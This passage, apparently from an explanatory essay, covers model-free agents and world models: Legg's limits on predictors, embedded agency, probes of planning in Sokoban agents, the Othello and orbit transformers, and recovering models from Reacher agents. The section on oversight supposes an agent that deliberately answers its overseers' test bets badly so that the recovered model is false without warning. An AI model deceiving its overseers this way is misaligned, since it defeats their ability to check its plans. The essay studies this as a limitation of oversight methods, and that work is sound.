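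$$K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor that can learn every sequence of up to 1,000 bits must itself have a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits. This holds even with unlimited memory, computing time and data.

Legg also shows that a predictor needs little more than this. Let $h$ be the number of programs up to $n$ bits long that produce an infinite sequence. A predictor that stores $h$ can run all the programs side by side until $h$ of them have written enough digits, then predict with one whose output matches the data so far. Without $h$, it could not determine how long to wait for the slow programs. Storing $h$ takes about $n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or 1,021 for $n = 1{,}000$.

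This result reflects an older conflict between wanting a universal predictor to learn every computable pattern and wanting it to be computable itself. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits the philosopher Hilary Putnam with bringing out the conflict in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Solomonoff's predictor has a very short definition, and it avoids Legg's bound only because it is incomputable.

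Legg argues that his results extend to reinforcement learning, since an agent has to predict which actions will lead to reward. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, its actions are predictions, and the same construction produces a sequence it fails to predict. The argument uses only the agent's output, so an agent without a model must be just as complex as one with a model.

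How much this matters in practice is less clear, because the sequences that require complex predictors are very slow to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, small predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$-th digit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute, for all large enough $n$. This predictor runs all short programs for a very long time, so it is too slow to use. Still, a short program could, in principle, learn to predict any world whose laws can be computed reasonably fast. AIXItl also has a very short program and relies on a limit on computing time in the same way.

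### When proofs run out

Legg's second result limits what any consistent system of mathematical axioms can prove about predictors, provided the system can express statements such as "this predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$". For every $n$ above some limit, such predictors exist, but the system cannot prove that any particular program is one of them.

The proof is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A search program could go through all valid proofs one by one until it finds a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, and then output that predictor. The program needs the axioms, a fixed amount of code and the number $n$. If the axioms and code take 5,000 bits and $n$ is one million, which takes another 20 bits to write down, the program is 5,020 bits long.

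If the search ever found a proof, it would output a predictor with a complexity of about 5,020 bits. But by the first result, a predictor this powerful must have a complexity of about a million bits, so the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms and computers, the limit is at an $n$ on the order of 1,000.

Legg concludes that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. That may be too pessimistic for agents that only face environments that run at a reasonable speed, because a small predictor exists for those environments and Legg proves that it works. His conclusion does mean that no one will be able to prove that a particular computable program is a powerful learner for *all* moderately complex environments.

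### A world that contains the agent

The sequence defeats Legg's predictor because it contains a copy of the predictor. The same could happen outside mathematics, for example if a trading program faced a competitor that had obtained its code. The usual theory treats the agent and its environment as separate, with only actions and percepts passing between them. Real agents are part of the world they act in, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discussed in 2019 under the name *embedded agency*.

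An embedded agent is smaller than its world. If its memory holds a billion bits and the rest of the world can store another billion, the world has far more possible states than the memory, so the agent cannot keep a separate record for each one. It may still know the world's laws if they are short, but it cannot track everything that happens or calculate all the consequences in time.

An agent's body is also part of the world. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. The robot cannot learn from this mistake, so its designers have to build in some ability to look after itself from the start, as evolution did by giving animals reflexes.

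AIXI cannot represent itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build larger classes of environments that remove this obstacle.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, goes further with an agent that averages over universes instead of environments. Each universe generates both the percepts and the agent's own actions. The agent has to find out which universe it is in, which includes finding out what kind of agent it is.

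Its own choices can then be evidence about others. Suppose that two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent will defect, since defecting pays more whatever the other does. But if an embedded agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability 0.9, it expects

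$$0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54 \text{ from cooperating and } 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.28 \text{ from defecting}$$

so it cooperates. A universal prior encourages such beliefs, because a universe with two copies of the same agent has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents. This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. It is controversial, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy to do anything, and causal decision theory recommends defecting for that reason.

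Meulemans and colleagues also argue that model-free learning is unsuitable for worlds with other learners. It adjusts the policy to fit past results, they write, but other agents change as they learn, so an agent needs to predict their future behaviour. This is a good objection to methods that assume a fixed environment. It is weaker against AIQI, whose return-predictors depend on the whole history and can predict that an action that used to yield high returns will soon stop doing so. Kim and Lee point out that their theorem covers environments that never stop changing.

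Reflective oracles solve the problem of self-reference but not that of size. No computer can do everything such an oracle does, so an agent that uses one has more computing power than any machine in a computable world. A small agent in a large world will usually have no exact description of that world or of its own returns in its hypothesis class. The grain-of-truth condition then fails, and the learning guarantees for AIXI and AIQI do not apply.

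## Do trained agents without a built-in model turn out to have one?

No trained network meets the conditions of these theorems exactly. Its training ends after a finite time, so AIQI's guarantee doesn't apply, and it will fail badly at some goals, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't strictly apply either. The theorems still suggest that if an agent is good at many long and varied goals, an investigator should be able to recover a fairly accurate model of whatever those goals depend on. If it is good at only one narrow task, there may be little to recover. The theorems don't establish whether either kind of agent uses a model or where in the network it might be, so researchers have to look inside the network.

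### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network called DRC that learns the game from reward alone. It has no component for predicting the next board, yet it solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move.

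In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a DRC agent trained for 250 million steps on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from a square's 32 numbers whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. With five possible outputs (four directions and "never"), the probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle itself. It did much better than a similar probe given only the raw board. A second probe could predict the agent's own movements.

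Together, the predictions for all the squares trace routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and saw the agent replace routes that turned out not to work. When they made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes predicted its later actions better.

The routes could still have had no influence on the agent's behaviour. To check, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's numbers as the agent played. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits, and after edits that used random patterns.

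| Layer edited | Agent takes its long route | With random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans, although the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

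A plan lists moves without the reasons they would work, so it is not yet a model. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found something closer to a model in the weights of a DRC network trained on 10-by-10 boards. Some of the network's internal numbers mean, for example, "a box on this square will move right". The weights pass each of these numbers to the next square in the same direction, where the box would land, so they encode the result of the move. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights "part of a learned transition model".

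When the researchers erased what the network had stored from earlier steps in the 59 channels that hold its routes, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%. They also got the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level, far bigger than any it had trained on, by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large.

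This agent pursued only one reward, but it probably learned so much because the walls, boxes and targets are arranged differently in every level. The board shows the agent a new goal each time, much as the screen showed the runner a new goal at every step. Only the rules of movement stay the same, so a network that can't memorise millions of levels benefits from learning those rules.

The network's design probably helped too, because it keeps separate numbers for each square and applies the same weights at every square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more common kind of network that played Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

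### Enough of the board

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They found that probes could read the position on the board from the network's activations, even though it had never been shown a board. Later work made this result harder to interpret. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a probe's success depends on whether it describes the pieces as black and white or relative to the player whose turn it is. In 2024, other researchers concluded that such a network relies on a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb.

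*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how networks of this kind learn something new. The researchers gave each Othello position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that relies on positions should give those sequences the same label.

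A transformer (the kind of network used in most language models) trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the same design with no Othello training scored 0.71. At telling different positions apart, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Yet the trained networks nearly always predicted legal moves.

Another test suggests how they manage this. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Their original training had covered only which moves were legal, and they had recovered "enough of" the board for that.

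### Orbits without forces

Their main experiment was about planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of the next position were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

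$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different, meaningless law to them in each of five samples of solar systems. One of these laws made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance at all. When a simpler learner received the true masses and positions, the same program found Newton's law.

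The network didn't have to compute forces to predict the orbits it was trained on. The simulated planets don't affect one another, so each keeps to an ellipse, and the network could continue the ellipse without representing why the planet follows it. The training data also contained almost no information about a planet's own mass, one of the quantities in Newton's law. Doubling a planet's mass doubles the force on it, but also doubles the force required to keep it on the same path. The missing information about mass can't explain the whole failure, though, because the network also got the effect of distance wrong.

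Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly learn a law about distance. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the network's internal representation had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds in that representation.

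Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to make the networks robust to their own small errors. Networks given a long history of positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while those given only the most recent positions came to represent forces, as Newton did.

Some arithmetic shows why a short history favours forces. If the time step $\Delta t$ is small, the last two positions and the acceleration $a$ determine the next position:

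$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1 and speed 1, and its position is recorded every $\Delta t = 0.2$. It was at $(0.980, -0.199)$ and is now at $(1, 0)$. Continuing in a straight line would take it to $(1.020, 0.199)$. Gravity accelerates it towards the sun at a rate of 1, which shifts this point by $1 \times \Delta t^2 = 0.04$ to $(0.980, 0.199)$, correct to three decimal places. A network given a hundred past positions can extend the curve, but one given only two has to compute the gravity term or something equivalent.

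Both kinds of network predict orbits well, so their performance on the original task doesn't distinguish them. This fits Nayebi's conclusion that an agent needs to keep only the distinctions that its tests require. The experiments don't contradict Richens and colleagues, because these networks predict sequences and don't choose actions to reach goals.

### Agents with a handful of goals

The closest test of the theorems on trained agents so far comes from Letcher and colleagues. Their method for recovering a model from an agent's values, called P-learning, adjusts a guess about the environment until it fits those values.

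They applied the method to agents that controlled Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents had learned, without a model, to move the fingertip to any of four points. Their values were rather inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. One possible reason is that small errors at each step accumulate in the values over time. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and each value is inconsistent with the next by 0.01, the values can be wrong by up to 1.

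Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, for goals the agents had never pursued, such as turning the joints at a given speed. The new policies were close to optimal in the real simulator, although the original rewards had depended only on position. This makes sense because the arm's next position depends on how fast it is moving.

They also varied the size of the agents' networks. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of $-0.98$ between reward and model error. This is the best evidence yet that performance and model accuracy go together. It doesn't show that the agents succeed because of a model, since more accurate value estimates would improve an agent's actions and also the data used to recover the model. The goals were also single targets, not the long chains in the theorem of Richens and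 colleagues.

Other experiments show that an accurate model is not enough for success. In ForkWorld, Yamin and colleagues told one agent with recurrent memory whether the controls for up and down were swapped. They could predict the next cell from its internal state without error, but the agent succeeded only 78% of the time. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model wrote programs that simulate small grid worlds. For a world with four rooms, 40 of 49 programs were exactly right, yet the exact models led to a return of only 0.049 out of a possible 0.639. The difficulty was working out the current state from limited observations and planning with limited computation.

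Language models might contain models of many environments because, as Zhu points out, predicting the next word of a text sometimes means predicting an action and sometimes its consequences. But nobody seems to have recovered transition probabilities from a language-model agent's choices yet.

An agent's model of its environment can be hard to infer from its choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent that moved almost optimally through grids where it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When one of two paths contained a key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. We can't tell from its choices whether it wrongly believed the key would help or simply tended to collect keys.

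### Does a better model mean a more capable agent?

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no model-free path to general agents, and they take this as a reason to build agents with explicit models. The experiments support the conclusion better than the recommendation. The Reacher agents learned by an ordinary model-free method, yet an accurate model could be calculated from their values after they had trained on only four goals. Bush and colleagues also note that DRC agents beat MuZero, which has an explicit model, at Sokoban.

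Another conclusion is that the accuracy of an agent's model limits its capability. This follows from reading the theorem backwards. Suppose the investigator recovers a transition probability of 0.45 when the true figure is 0.35. An error of 0.1 is possible only if

$$(n-1)(1-\delta) \le \frac{2 \times 0.35 \times 0.65}{0.1^2} = 45.5$$

At depth $n = 200$, $\delta$ is therefore at least 0.77, so the agent's chance of success on at least one goal of that depth or less is under a quarter of the best possible. But that goal could be one of the investigator's artificial bets, and the agent might still do well at every task people want it to do.

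Richens and colleagues go further and argue that training an agent to generalise across a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. I think this is too strong unless "a wide range" includes tasks that test nearly everything about the world. The orbit network did well at a demanding task without learning the mechanics behind it. The argument is more convincing for an agent that has to handle any goal someone gives it.

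### Could overseers use the agent's own model?

Several AI safety proposals need an accurate model of the world, for instance to check a plan before an agent carries it out. A capable agent may know more about its environment than its overseers do. Richens and colleagues suggest that the overseers could recover a model from the agent itself. They point out that this model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, which is when oversight matters most.

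The idea is attractive, but the number of questions is a problem. The maze in which Lu and colleagues tested their method has 625 states and 5 actions, which gives about 1.95 million transition probabilities. At five questions each, an investigator would need almost ten million answers, unless he could rule out most transitions beforehand. Outside a simulation, he wouldn't have a complete list of states. Richens and colleagues themselves call for methods that scale better.

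The theorem also assumes that the agent tries to win the investigator's bets and is good at it. If an agent deliberately placed some bets badly to mislead its overseers, the method would return false probabilities with no warning. Lu and colleagues' method can detect false answers only where the examiner already has a good estimate of the truth. In their experiments, the error for transitions that failed certification stayed high however deep the goals were.

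Access to the agent's internals would help with some of this. In Sokoban, researchers can read what the agent is about to do, which may be more useful to an overseer than knowing how boxes move. Some of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found predict moves more than ten steps ahead. But the game's clear squares and directions helped them, and an overseer of a more general agent might not know what to look for.

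The Reacher agents had trained only on positions, but their values contained enough information for someone else to build nearly optimal policies for speeds. Testing an agent only on the goals it trained for can therefore underestimate what others could do with its knowledge.

### What "no explicit model" promises in practice

Kim and Lee's more modest conclusion, that asymptotic optimality doesn't require an explicit model, follows from their proof. But the proof doesn't limit how long an agent may take to approach optimal performance, so it is weak evidence about whether designers with limited data and computing power should leave a model out.

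Leaving an explicit world model out of an agent's design is not a reliable safeguard against planning far ahead. The Sokoban agents were trained without one, but they still learned to form plans and acquired part of a transition model.
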